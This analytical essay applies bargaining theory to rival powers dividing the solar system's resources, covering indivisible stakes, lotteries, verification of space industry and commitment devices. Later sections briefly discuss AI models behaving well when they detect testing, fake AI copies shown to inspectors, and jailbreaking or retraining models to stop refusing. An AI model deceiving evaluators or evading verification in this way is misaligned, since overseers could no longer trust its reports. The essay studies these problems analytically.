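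Both sides would gain by disarming together and sharing the savings, but neither can be sure that the other will stay disarmed. Deeper cuts also increase what a side can gain by cheating and striking first. Ten hidden weapons hardly matter when each side has a thousand, but they could decide a war when the other side has none.

War saves the cost of arms only if the winner never has to arm again. That might be true if the winner had only one rival. In a solar system with three or more armed powers, the winner would end the war weaker than those that stayed out, and would have to keep paying for its defence.

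## Stakes that resist sharing

So far the rivals could divide the prize in any proportion. A stake is indivisible when the rivals have only a few ways of dividing it and all of these fall outside the bargaining range. Suppose A and B are equally strong, the prize is worth 100 and a war costs each side 10. Both would accept any division that gives A between 40 and 60. If the whole prize has to go to one side, A can get only 0 or 100, and the side left with nothing would rather fight.

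Whether a stake is indivisible depends on how much each side would lose in a war over it, as well as on the object itself. If each side expected to lose more than it gained by fighting, even the side that got nothing in a settlement would be better off than if it had fought, so neither would fight over the prize.

Some stakes cannot be physically divided. Others are strategically indivisible, because whoever holds one half is at the mercy of whoever holds the other. Still others are morally indivisible, because one side will not trade them for anything. Fearon suggests the Spanish throne and the abortion debate as possible examples of indivisible issues, but finds neither wholly convincing.

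### Sunlight, ore and orbits

The bulk of the solar system passes the physical test easily. Rivals can share ore by the tonne and sunlight by the watt.

Orbits are harder to share, because a collector cannot hover over its owner's half of the Sun, and two circular orbits of the same size always cross unless they lie in the same plane. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimates how long a swarm would last if its collectors moved on random orbits and nobody steered them. In a complete swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, a typical collector would have its first collision within about two months. A chain reaction like Kessler syndrome could then destroy the swarm in little more than two days. According to *Dust to Dust* (2026), the danger begins when orbits start to cross.

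Two owners in the same region would therefore need a common traffic plan, even if they didn't trust each other. War also becomes less attractive, because a battle that knocked out the steering systems could cause collisions that grind down the winner's collectors along with the loser's.

### Building in front of a rival

The orbits closest to the Sun are the best place to start building solar collectors. At a tenth of Earth's distance, sunlight is a hundred times as strong, and surrounding the Sun takes a hundredth of the material. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) concludes that builders who cannot yet catch most of a star's light should put their collectors as close to it as the equipment can survive. Heat limits how close that is. At a tenth of Earth's distance, a dark sheet that radiates from both faces reaches about 1,050 kelvin,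 which would melt aluminium.

Collectors close to the Sun also shade everything farther out. If A's collectors move on random orbits inside B's, they block a fraction 1 − e^(−τ) of the light, where τ is their total area divided by the area of the sphere on which they orbit. At τ = 1, A takes 63 per cent of the light and B gets 37 per cent, and at τ = 3, B gets only 5 per cent. With collectors of 2.7 kilograms per square metre, reaching τ = 1 at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun would take about a tenth of the Moon's mass. B's obvious response is to build even closer, which starts a race inward that continues until the heat is too great for collectors.

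Shading hardly matters while a swarm blocks only a thousandth of the Sun's light. But if the swarm doubled every six months, it would block about half the light within five years.

A treaty could cap the optical depth of A's inner swarm at τ = 0.69, which lets half the light through to B. But B would keep its half only as long as A chose not to add more collectors, and A could reach τ = 3 in two doublings, or about a year. B would be safer if the two sides alternated thin layers, each owning half of the innermost orbits, although they would then have to steer around each other permanently.

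How much B loses also depends on what the rivals want energy for. Used energy leaves a swarm as heat, and a colder swarm farther out can run on that heat. By the 2023 paper's formulas, an inner swarm at 1,000 kelvin could use at most 83 per cent of the sunlight, and an outer one at 300 kelvin could still use up to 70 per cent of the same energy. But the outer swarm would need about 120 times the area, which at the weight above would take as much material as eight planets the size of Mercury.

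This second use works for running homes and factories. It adds nothing for power that leaves the system, or for computers at the theoretical limit of efficiency, where any computing the inner swarm does reduces what the outer swarm can do. Rivals who mainly wanted computation and had nearly perfect computers would have more to fight over than rivals who wanted places to live.

### A square kilometre on the Moon

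Some sites are scarce. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016) describes ridges and crater rims near the Moon's poles that get sunlight almost all the time, some of them near permanently dark craters that may hold ice. These sunlit sites cover about one square kilometre in total, roughly one part in 40 million of the lunar surface, so a single country or company could occupy them all.

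A country might be able to keep others off one of these ridges without breaking the law. Elvis and colleagues imagine a country laying a 100-metre wire along a ridge as a radio telescope for watching the Sun. The Outer Space Treaty bans claims to territory, but it also requires visitors to avoid interfering with a station's normal operations, and any electrical equipment nearby would spoil the telescope's readings. Nobody else could then use the ridge, even though the country had not claimed it. Other states could ask for consultations, but the treaty has no mechanism for settling the dispute.

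Governments already worry about this. NASA plans to build humanity's first lunar outpost, a permanent base near the Moon's South Pole (Baird, 2026, *Moon Base*). China planned to send its Chang'e-7 lander to Shackleton crater, in the same region, in August 2026, but called off the launch hours before lift-off. *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, thought the United States "may have dodged a bullet", because the lander could have denied others access to some of the best spots.

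Still, rivals can share a ridge by running cables from a common solar array, taking turns or building upwards. Near the South Pole, the areas on the ground that get sunlight more than 70 per cent of the time measure only a few hundred square metres each, but ten metres up, a region of 200 by 500 metres gets sunlight more than 90 per cent of the time.

A square kilometre is also worth almost nothing compared with the Sun's output. It matters if it lets one side start its industry earlier and build up a lead. The rivals would then be fighting over the lead, and they could bargain about that directly.

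### The final say

The hardest thing to divide is probably the final say over rules for the whole solar system, such as how to settle traffic disputes near the Sun, who may build weapons there and who may send machines to other stars. Rivals can split these questions up, vote on them or give each other vetoes. But they cannot share a decisive strategic advantage, which is one side's ability to force its answer on everyone.

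The rivals might still trade the final say for something else. In the example with equal sides, suppose the prize of 100 consists of the final say and a remainder that they can divide freely. If A takes the final say, B needs at least 40 from the remainder to accept peace. A deal therefore exists as long as the final say is worth no more than 60, or one and a half times everything else in the solar system. If it is worth 80, B can get at most 20 from a deal and would prefer war, which is worth 40 to B.

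The value of such a side payment may depend on the thing B gave up. If B gives A control of the rules in exchange for asteroids, A can later rewrite those rules and make the asteroids worth as little as A likes.

### Caring about what happens everywhere

Dividing territory satisfies people who mainly care about their own part, but it does much less for someone who thinks nobody anywhere should be made to suffer. The owner of a large swarm could run enormous numbers of digital minds in misery, and a person who finds this monstrous will object just as much if it happens in the other half of the solar system.

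Suppose A wants no suffering permitted anywhere, and B wants to do as it likes. Whether a split can work depends on how A values a partial ban. If A thinks the harm is proportional to the territory where it happens, an even split is worth 50 to A and war is worth 40, so A accepts the split. If A counts anything short of a complete ban as total failure, the same split is worth 0, and A fights because war offers an even chance of a ban everywhere.

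But A and B can bargain over more than territory. B could keep its half and accept a ban on cruelty there. If B would accept the ban in return for 5 units of energy, and A would give up to 30 for it, any amount in between leaves both better off. Most governments and companies would probably give up the freedom to be cruel for very little, because they have no use for it. A would need some way to check what happens inside B's computers, but that is a problem of verification, not indivisibility.

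No such trade is available when the two sides hold absolute and opposite views about what should happen anywhere in the solar system. A might demand a ban on creating any mind that could suffer, while B thinks it has a duty to create as many minds as possible and accepts that some will suffer. Both would then care about what happens on every asteroid. Few parties may hold such views, but even a small one would be enough to create this problem if it controlled a powerful AI.

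### Drawing lots

Even then, Powell argues, the rivals would do better to hold a lottery than to fight. War also gives the whole prize to one side at random, but it destroys part of the prize. If A wins with probability p and war destroys a share d, war is worth p(1 − d) to A, while a lottery with the same odds is worth p. In the example, a fair coin toss is worth 50 to each side and war is worth 40. A leader who likes to gamble would also prefer the lottery, because it does no damage.

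After the toss, the loser has nothing but could still expect 40 from fighting. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves two companies the expense of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. A bargain that both sides prefer to war therefore always exists, but they have no way to bind the loser to it. So Clifton counts indivisibility as a separate cause of war only when the rivals cannot randomise.

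A lottery can replace war only if its odds roughly match the sides' strength. *Parity Promotes Peace* (2013) models rivals who can use only a fair coin, and finds that a much stronger side prefers to fight. If side A has a 75 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and would lose 10 by fighting, it expects 65 from war and would refuse a coin toss worth 50. Both sides would accept a lottery that gave A a 75 per cent chance.

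People accept a lost coin toss more often than theory predicts. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, had 198 students compete in fixed pairs for a one-dollar prize, thirty times. A coin toss provisionally awarded the prize, but either player could reject the result and start a contest in which both spent money to improve their odds. A player who cared only about money could expect about 25 cents from the contest, so no such player should have accepted a loss. When the computer tossed the coin automatically, 58 per cent of losers accepted. When players had to pay five cents each for the toss, pairs used it only about a quarter of the time, but 78 per cent of losers then accepted. The fee seems to have screened out players who never meant to honour the result.

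I doubt a great power would behave like this over the Sun. The students met the same partner thirty times, so a player who gave way in one round could hope the partner would give way in the next, and each loss was tiny.

Rivals can make a lottery less likely to leave the loser with a reason to fight by drawing many small lots instead of one large one. Fearon notes that Mafia families shared out construction contracts by lottery, apparently to avoid wars among themselves. Suppose A and B toss a coin for each of a hundred sites worth 1 apiece, and either would have a reason to fight if it ended up with fewer than 40. The chance of that is about one in thirty, whereas a single toss for all the sites would certainly leave one side with a reason to fight. Drawing many lots helps with ridges, craters and orbital slots, but not with the final say, because there is only one.

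### Sacred ground and very long plans

Compromise may be harder than these models suggest when people are attached to a place. Toft (2001) argues in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* that talks between a state and an ethnic minority fail when the minority demands sovereignty over the land it occupies and the state regards that land as indivisible. War is less likely if only one of these conditions holds, and very unlikely if neither does. She has since added very long time horizons to the argument, using Russia's two wars in Chechnya as the example. People who think of their nation as eternal, or expect an eternal reward, weigh a war's losses over some years against a gain they believe will last forever.

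Actors who plan for millions of years seem to be an extreme case, because they would see almost no loss in a war that only delayed industry by a few years.

However, patience also makes it easier to take turns. Suppose two rivals alternate in holding the final say for fifty years each. To a government that values each year 5 per cent less than the one before, the turns of the side that goes first are worth 93 per cent of the total. If the discount is 0.1 per cent a year, they are worth 51 per cent. Very patient rivals could therefore treat alternation as nearly an even split, provided that whoever went first handed over power after fifty years.

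Long plans also differ from sacred claims because they concern quantities, which can be divided. A planner who wants as much energy as possible over a million years does not care which asteroids supply it. Mercury has no ancestral graves, and no minority lives there to demand sovereignty. Fearon points out that princes bought, sold and partitioned land quite freely before nationalism made this much harder on Earth, and territory in space is still closer to land in the princes' time.

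That could change. Powell cites two political scientists who argue that disputes make territory seem indivisible. Goddard attributes this to the way the parties justify their claims while bargaining, and Hassner argues that it happens as a dispute drags on. A government that spent twenty years telling its voters that the Moon's south pole was theirs by right might no longer be able to sell or share any of it, or let a lottery decide who gets it.

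## What AI could help rivals verify

Suppose A and B have agreed on how to split the solar system. Each would then need verification, a way of checking that the other was keeping to its share without relying on its word. A would have to check at least four things about B:

- how much industry B has in space, and how fast it is growing
- whether B has hidden weapons
- whether B is running AI models or computers that it has not declared
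- how the AI systems that B has declared would behave

The industry is probably the easiest to check, because it is large and hot.

### Whether a swarm could pass for a mine

A builder might disguise the start of a Dyson swarm as asteroid mining. Mines need solar panels too, so the builder could keep its collectors near the asteroid and say they power the mine. Thin collectors would be almost invisible from Earth when edge-on to it, and the Sun's glare would hide a site on the far side of the Sun.

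Heat is harder to disguise. Nearly all the sunlight that industry absorbs leaves as heat, which infrared telescopes can detect. A square kilometre of dark collectors in the main asteroid belt gives off about as much heat as an asteroid one kilometre across, and the belt has roughly a million of those. A thousand square kilometres give off as much as an asteroid 36 kilometres across, and astronomers already know all the asteroids of that size. If the industry grew a thousandfold every five years, as in Armstrong's scheme for Mercury, it could pass for an undiscovered asteroid for about five years.

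Turning the collectors edge-on to Earth would do little to hide them in the asteroid belt. Seen from there, Earth is never more than about 22 degrees from the Sun, so a panel that faces the Sun also faces Earth. A panel turned edge-on to Earth would lose at least 63 per cent of its power, and all of it whenever Earth passed between the panel and the Sun. Hiding panels this way would be easier closer to the Sun, but a few telescopes on different orbits would remove most of the blind spots, including the one behind the Sun.

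Better telescopes also give earlier warning. If industry doubles every six months, a telescope that can detect a swarm a tenth as large finds it 20 months sooner. Repeated measurements of the swarm's heat show its growth rate. Over six months, the heat from an industry that doubles every year rises by 41 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for one that doubles every eighteen months. These measurements cannot show whether the owner is holding back a faster design.

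Launches are easy to see but less informative. A rival can count the rockets and estimate their cargo, but the first machines for a swarm might look just like the first machines for a mine. Later generations would be built in space, except for any parts that space factories cannot make, such as advanced computer chips. As long as a site has to import its chips, a rival can estimate an upper limit on its growth by counting the shipments.

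A site's heat shows how much energy it uses but not what for, so the two sides would also need accounts of what it produces. A thousand square kilometres of collectors in the asteroid belt that turned a third of their sunlight into power could supply enough energy to refine about 39 million tonnes of metal a year, at the 50 megajoules per kilogram that aluminium takes. If the company sold only one million tonnes, B would have to explain where the rest of the energy went. AI could do this bookkeeping for thousands of sites at once.

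All this suggests that a builder could hide a small swarm, but not a large one, for a few years. That is a long time if the industry doubles every few months.

### Weapons and computers

A weapon can be small and give off almost no heat, like a missile stored in the shade of an asteroid. A station that beams power to a factory could also beam it at a rival. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how such overlap between civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. In Katzke and Futerman's summary, arms control is least likely to work when outsiders cannot easily tell the uses apart and the technology is built deeply into a country's economy and armed forces.

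Off-world industry does badly on both counts. Rivals could partly avoid the problem with a treaty on shares, since they can count every collector whatever its purpose, but not with a ban on beam weapons.

Large-scale computing on Earth has so far been hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman expect that building superintelligence would take huge data centres, which satellites can see. They would also use whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips. They concede that verification gets harder if developers can spread training across many sites or find methods that need much less computing. A chip could keep a signed record of what it has run, but a state that makes its own chips can leave that feature out.

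In space, a mine could hide a data centre's power use. The mine in the example above has about 60 gigawatts, and 6 of them would run an enormous data centre. B could shift that tenth of the mine's power from smelting to computing without changing the heat that A sees, so A would need inspectors inside the mine to find out.

### How reliable the checks must be

Katzke and Futerman think imperfect checks would be enough for a treaty against superintelligence. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by holding back if it thinks the other is at least 11 per cent likely to do the same.

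The example assumes that winning the race is worth little, because the winner risks a war, losing control of its AI or losing its democracy. If racing alone were worth 9, each side would need to be 50 per cent sure that the other would not race, and at 9.9, 91 per cent sure. A quiet grab of the Sun's energy by a government that already had AI under control looks more like one of these two cases, so the checks would have to be better than in the example.

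*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives a fuller model of the temptation to cheat. In a simplified version with round numbers, rivals A and B compete for a prize worth 100. Without a deal, an arms race leaves A with 50 and B with 30 and wastes 20. A deal can give B up to 50 without hurting A. But B could secretly try to build a new weapon, with a one-in-four chance of success. The weapon would raise B's share to 80. If the attempt fails and A notices, the deal collapses and B gets 30. If it fails and A doesn't notice, B keeps its 50.

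Cheating is worth 57.5 to B if A never notices a failed attempt and 42.5 if A always does. B does better to comply if A would notice at least half of failed attempts. A has to watch B more closely if an attempt is more likely to succeed, or if success would bring B more, as it would after deep cuts in arms.

Rivals can check some limits without each other's cooperation. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit capital ships, the largest warships, whose construction their spies could follow. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Like capital ships, solar collectors would be relatively easy to monitor without inspections, so rivals could plausibly agree on shares of collectors before they agreed on anything about weapons or AI.

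### When an inspection helps the inspector attack

If spying from outside isn't enough, B can let A's inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections had no other effect, B could always open up enough to make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see immediately if B started to arm, so A would be no worse off than if there had never been a deal. Until then, both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

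In practice, inspectors learn things they were not sent to find. Suppose that inspections thorough enough to catch B's cheating also show A where B's forces are, so that a surprise attack becomes worth 60 to A. B could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 42.5 to B. Together the two sides need at least 102.5, but there is only 100 to share. In this example, no deal survives once a surprise attack is worth more than 57.5 to A. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. It is also a commitment problem, because B would accept inspections if A could credibly promise not to use what it learned about B's forces.

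In Coe and Vaynman's most painful case, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him, which it was in fact trying to do. The Americans could not tell whether the regime was hiding weapons or only trying to protect itself. Because Iraq had concealed its weapons programmes successfully in the past, American intelligence agencies did not take the lack of evidence as a sign of innocence, and the United States invaded in 2003.

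Because of the same fear, the Cold War rivals mostly agreed to limits that each could check from outside. They accepted inspections only when these seemed unlikely to reveal much else, as with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman's three groups of cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but the trade-off may not have caused all of it, since Britain, France and the superpowers also had other reasons to keep arming.

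The trade-off is worse when the inspected site is near something secret. Inspecting a civilian smelter in a country with a free press reveals little, but inspecting a smelter on the same asteroid as a missile store reveals a lot. B can make inspections safer by keeping the two apart. Katzke and Futerman similarly suggest keeping the computers that train the most advanced AI models away from those that run military systems.

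### An inspector that forgets

A human inspector who tours a base remembers its layout, but an AI inspector could be erased after reporting its findings. The two sides could agree on an AI system, run it on a sealed computer in B's territory and give it access to B's sites and records. It would send out only "compliant" or "not compliant", and then B would wipe the computer while A's officials watched. A would learn whether B had kept the treaty but nothing about where to strike, so the inspection would not make a surprise attack more attractive to A.

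Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on a simpler version, a device that measures a warhead and shows only a green or a red light. An AI system could judge much messier questions, such as whether a factory's records match its output or whether a computer program is a weapon.

Even one-word answers can reveal secrets. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one site out of a million, so the treaty would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often A could ask them. False alarms are another problem. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never raises a false alarm. An inspector that was wrong once in a thousand daily checks would accuse an innocent side about every three years, and because the inspector had deleted the evidence, neither side could prove whether the accusation was correct.

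The inspector also cannot judge what B keeps from it. B might show it a staged factory and leave another off the list. The inspector would therefore work best alongside the telescopes, which A can use to detect a site and measure its power use.

### Showing secrets only to a rival who is bound

To reach a bargain, B may need to prove that it is strong without exposing how it could be beaten. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) examine such a case in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. B has a weak point in one of two places, and A does not know which. If A's inspectors measure B's strength, they will also find the weak point.

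Suppose B is strong and would get 50 from a war, while A would get 30. A thinks B is probably weak and offers only 20. If A struck B's weak point, A would gain 8 and B would lose 25. If A struck the wrong place, A would lose 12, so it does not risk a strike without knowing where the weak point is. If B let the inspectors in, A would raise its offer to 50 and then strike, leaving B with 25. B does better to keep its secrets and get 50 by fighting, as in the earlier case of the secret weapon.

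Conditional disclosure solves this. B reveals its private information only if A is bound not to misuse it. In the model, each side hands its decisions to a program that can read the other side's program. B's program checks whether A's program is committed to accept an agreed division, leave the weak point alone and disclose A's own secrets. If it is, B's program discloses everything and they divide the prize, for example 45 for A and 55 for B, which is better for both than war. If it isn't, B's program discloses nothing and B fights.

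DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any feasible division can be stable if it gives each side at least what it could secure while the others withheld their secrets and did their best to punish it. A division is stable when no side gains by switching to a different program on its own. Every deal that meets this condition and wastes nothing is therefore available, which is not true if the sides can only choose between revealing and hiding their secrets.

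Two programs that each wait to see what the other does could wait forever. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each program has a small probability of cooperating without checking, decided by a random signal that both can see, so the chain of checks always ends. Cheating can sometimes succeed, but when the probability of cooperating without checking is 1 per cent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 units from a prize of 100.

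The proof assumes that the sides start with the same view of how likely each kind of opponent is. It also assumes that whatever a side discloses is true, that the programs can read each other, and that the commitments are binding. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no human institution or AI system has these abilities today, and they present the result as a standard to aim for.

They also sketch how AI agents might come closer to it. Each agent would put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies could read each other's code but do nothing outside. The copies would then report what the agents had committed to. If a copy tried to pass on anything the other side had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. A would still learn something from the result, because a settlement generous to B suggests that B is strong, but A would not learn where B's weak point is.

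### Whether the copy is genuine

B could put a fake copy in the box, one that is honest and peaceful while the system that actually commands B's machines has other instructions. Or the copy might be genuine, but B might have a stronger system switched off somewhere, ready to take over. DiGiovanni and Clifton name the first problem as an obstacle, since someone who shares a program still has to show that the program governs their behaviour. A cleverer AI might find ways to prove this that people have not thought of, but it might equally find better ways to fake it.

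Cryptography can now do some of this verification. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype, FlashProve, that lets an AI company commit to a particular model and then attach to each answer a mathematical proof that this model produced it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check whether developers are obeying limits on the pace of AI development. They could also show one rival that a verdict of "compliant" came from the AI inspector both sides had agreed on.

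The proofs have an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Rivals could reduce this with spot checks. If A could demand a proof for one answer in a thousand, chosen at random after B had given the answers, the overhead would fall to between 7 and 9.5 per cent. Over a million answers, these checks would almost certainly catch a fake model that gave one answer in a hundred, but they would almost certainly miss one that B used only once, to order an attack.

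A proof also shows only which model answered, not whether the same model controls the weapons or would behave tomorrow as it did in testing. A could connect the proofs to the weapons by requiring machines to act only on orders that come with a proof, but A would then have to inspect the machines.

### Outsiders checking a willing developer

The closest thing to a real trial is the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the initial pilot, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, later let METR review the company's claims about risk.

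Anthropic claimed that its Claude models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this claim using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or cut any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess in October was that Anthropic was right about models as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

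Verification is difficult partly because a model may behave well when it detects that somebody is testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, since models may detect tests more often than the company believes. A treaty inspector would face the same problem with an AI system whose owner wanted it to pass inspection.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, this time with extensive access to private data. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. Much like the forgetful inspector, it saw the secrets and passed on the verdict, but its staff still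 remember the secrets.

However, METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If friendly experts with access to private data cannot say for certain whether a company has crossed its own threshold, a one-word report on a rival state's AI would often be a guess. Treaties would do better to limit things that inspectors can count, such as chips or electricity.

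Anthropic also wanted the review and could set its terms. A government that suspects its rival of planning to dominate it would be much less forthcoming, and its staff would be far more skilled at deception.

### Seeing a rival pull ahead

Perfect verification would let A watch B's rise in detail but would not stop it. Detecting a breach would not ensure that A could do anything about it. B may also grow stronger without breaking any rule, and clear information about that growth can make a preventive war more likely.

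In the earlier case, A attacks once it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that B's AI programme will succeed. Suppose that 5 per cent of such programmes do succeed. If A cannot see inside them, it leaves B alone. If inspectors can tell A which ones are about to succeed, A attacks those, and there is a war 5 per cent of the time instead of never. But if 20 per cent of programmes succeed, inspections reduce how often A attacks from every time to one time in five. Verification therefore helps most when rivals already think each other's programmes are likely enough to succeed to justify an attack.

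Similarly, detecting B's swarm twenty months earlier gives A more time to negotiate or start its own swarm, but also that much longer to attack while B's swarm is still small enough to destroy.

Secrecy does not solve B's problem, because rivals who cannot copy its progress have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that tight security concentrates the work in fewer places, which makes a single strike more effective. But Patell and Guest argue that rivals are easier to reassure while they doubt that B will succeed. Inspectors could remove that doubt, so a government that had broken no rule might still have good reason to keep them out.

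## Promises that hold after one side pulls ahead

Suppose B is about to pull ahead and offers A half of the solar system's resources if A does not attack first. A has to judge whether B will keep its promise later, when B may be strong enough to take nearly everything. B could make the promise more credible by accepting a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. But the device has to keep working after B becomes far stronger, when it may also have different leaders.

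Patell and Guest distinguish two problems. The first is that a stronger B has more to gain from breaking its word, and any fixed penalty hurts it less. A fine that would ruin a government today could be trivial to one whose economy had grown a thousandfold. The second is that B's aims may drift towards domination.

In their model, A prefers peace only if the chance that B turns aggressive is no greater than A's loss from fighting now divided by its loss from B's domination. If those losses are 10 and 50, the limit is 20 per cent. If each election in B has a one-in-ten chance of producing an aggressive government, the risk reaches 19 per cent after two elections and 27 per cent after three. Trust in B's good character could therefore keep A from attacking for two elections at most. A device strong enough to restrain even an aggressive government would keep the peace for longer, because it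 would matter less who won each election.

### Why paying in advance proves little

Governments often back their promises by accepting costs. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification, which sorts these costs by when a government incurs them and whether its later conduct changes them.

| Cost | When the government pays | Effect of its later conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
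| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its promise | Public anger after a broken vow |
| Sunk | At once | None | Calling up troops |
| Instalment | Later, often every year | None | Running a military base abroad |
| Reducible | At once | It recovers some of the cost by acting as it said it would | Building bomb shelters, which pay off if it fights |

Sunk and instalment costs fail to prove restraint because an aggressive government will pay them and wait. Suppose a preventive war would cost B 10, and an aggressive B could gain 40 by dominating A later. A restrained B would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive B would pay up to 50, because peace also gives it the chance to gain the 40. Any price high enough to deter an aggressive B would therefore also deter a restrained one. Paying can prove resolve, because a resolved state will pay more than a bluffer, but it can't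 prove restraint when an aggressive government will pay more than a restrained one.

Tying hands works in principle, because B is penalized only if it breaks its promise. A penalty above 40 would restrain even an aggressive B, so A would not need to find out which kind of government it faced. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation, which is unlikely to be that large. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the United States gained by it. Other governments punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate in future, which matters little to a state that no longer needs their cooperation.

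A government could make a first strike politically harder by giving its legislature a say. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States require the president to consult Congress before any first strike. The requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, or that the president expects to last that long. A strike carried out by machines in an afternoon might meet neither condition.

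### Taking away the option

B could also try to make itself unable to dominate, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. If it works, the size of B's temptation no longer matters. Their main example is an AI system that lacks the abilities needed for a decisive strategic advantage, or that refuses to use them even when its operator asks.

Developers cannot yet build such a system reliably. Users often get AI models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. A would therefore have to check the original model, make sure nobody had altered it since, and rule out secret models. Even an honest guarantee could be incomplete, because a model that refuses to design weapons may still speed up research that other people turn into weapons.

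B could also use a restrained model to build an unrestrained successor. Patell and Guest consider a chain of guarantees, in which each system helps to build the next only if the new one carries the same restriction. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing the restriction on, the restriction would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. A chain that worked might also be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong. A technique that locked in respect for other countries' sovereignty could also lock in much worse goals.

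Another approach is to build the rules into the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that verification alone would leave an agreement unstable if a short breach could win a decisive strategic advantage, because the victim might have proof of the breach but no time to respond. If A could see violations almost as they happened, B would have to gain that advantage extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. Hardware that enforced the rules would not depend on A's response. According to Patell and Guest, the technology may take several years to develop. It would also restrain only the chips that contained it, so a secret factory making ordinary chips would defeat it.

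### A bond the stronger side would lose

Reducible costs are more promising than sunk costs because B can recover them only by keeping its word. In escrow, for example, a third party holds something valuable that B loses if it breaks its promise.

B has to put up a very large bond. Suppose the agreement gives B 50 out of 100, and breaking it would raise B's share to 90. If B breaks it, there is an 80 per cent chance that the third party will destroy the bond. B then gains 40 and expects to lose 0.8 times the bond, so it keeps its promise only if the bond is worth more than 50, which is B's whole share under the agreement.

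The required bond grows as B gets stronger. If B could take 99, the bond would have to exceed 61. Patell and Guest also note that a dominant B might take its bond back by force. If that cut the chance of punishment to 40 per cent, even the original gain of 40 would require a bond of 100, the entire prize. The third party could make seizing the bond harder by destroying it at the first sign of a breach, which would force B to attack two countries at once.

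A bond of fixed size also shrinks relative to a growing economy. If B's economy doubles every year, a bond that starts at half the size of the economy will equal less than 2 per cent of it after five years. B could keep adding to the bond or put up something that growth does not make more plentiful. Patell and Guest suggest historical artefacts, though a government ready to subjugate a rival would probably be willing to lose them.

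AI chips would make a better bond. If B got its bond back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. But B could keep chips in another country indefinitely and still use them over the internet, so it would not need them back. If B broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

Chips also make a more efficient bond, because B might need them to carry out the breach. If losing them would cut B's gain from 40 to 20, and the chance of punishment were 80 per cent, a bond worth 30 would be enough.

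Few countries could refuse to hand the chips back to a great power that threatened them. B could also lose its bond by mistake. If the host had a 1 per cent chance each year of wrongly finding a breach, B would have about an 18 per cent chance of losing the bond within twenty years. A would have a motive to raise that chance by faking evidence of a breach.

### Weapons that cannot start a war

Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest take the idea from *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's 1980s book on nanotechnology. Shields would reduce the advantage of striking first, which can cause a pre-emptive war even between equals. In the earlier example of two equal rivals, an even split would be possible again if shields made up enough of both arsenals to cut the first striker's chance of winning from 65 per cent to below 60.

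Governments already lock some nuclear weapons with permissive action links, which prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation but leave the state free to attack. The lock on a shield would have to restrain the state that built it. That state's rival would need to know that the shields were genuine and that the state had few other weapons, including secret replacements without the lock.

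Both sides would also have reason to fool the sensors. B could stage an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, while A could hide a real attack to keep B's defences locked. When they negotiated the rules, each would push for a trigger that it secretly knew how to fake. A simpler rule is harder to cheat. For example, a missile that disables itself over a rival's territory needs only to track its own position. A power station in space could be similarly limited in where it points its beam, though the forbidden directions would keep changing as the rival's collectors orbited.

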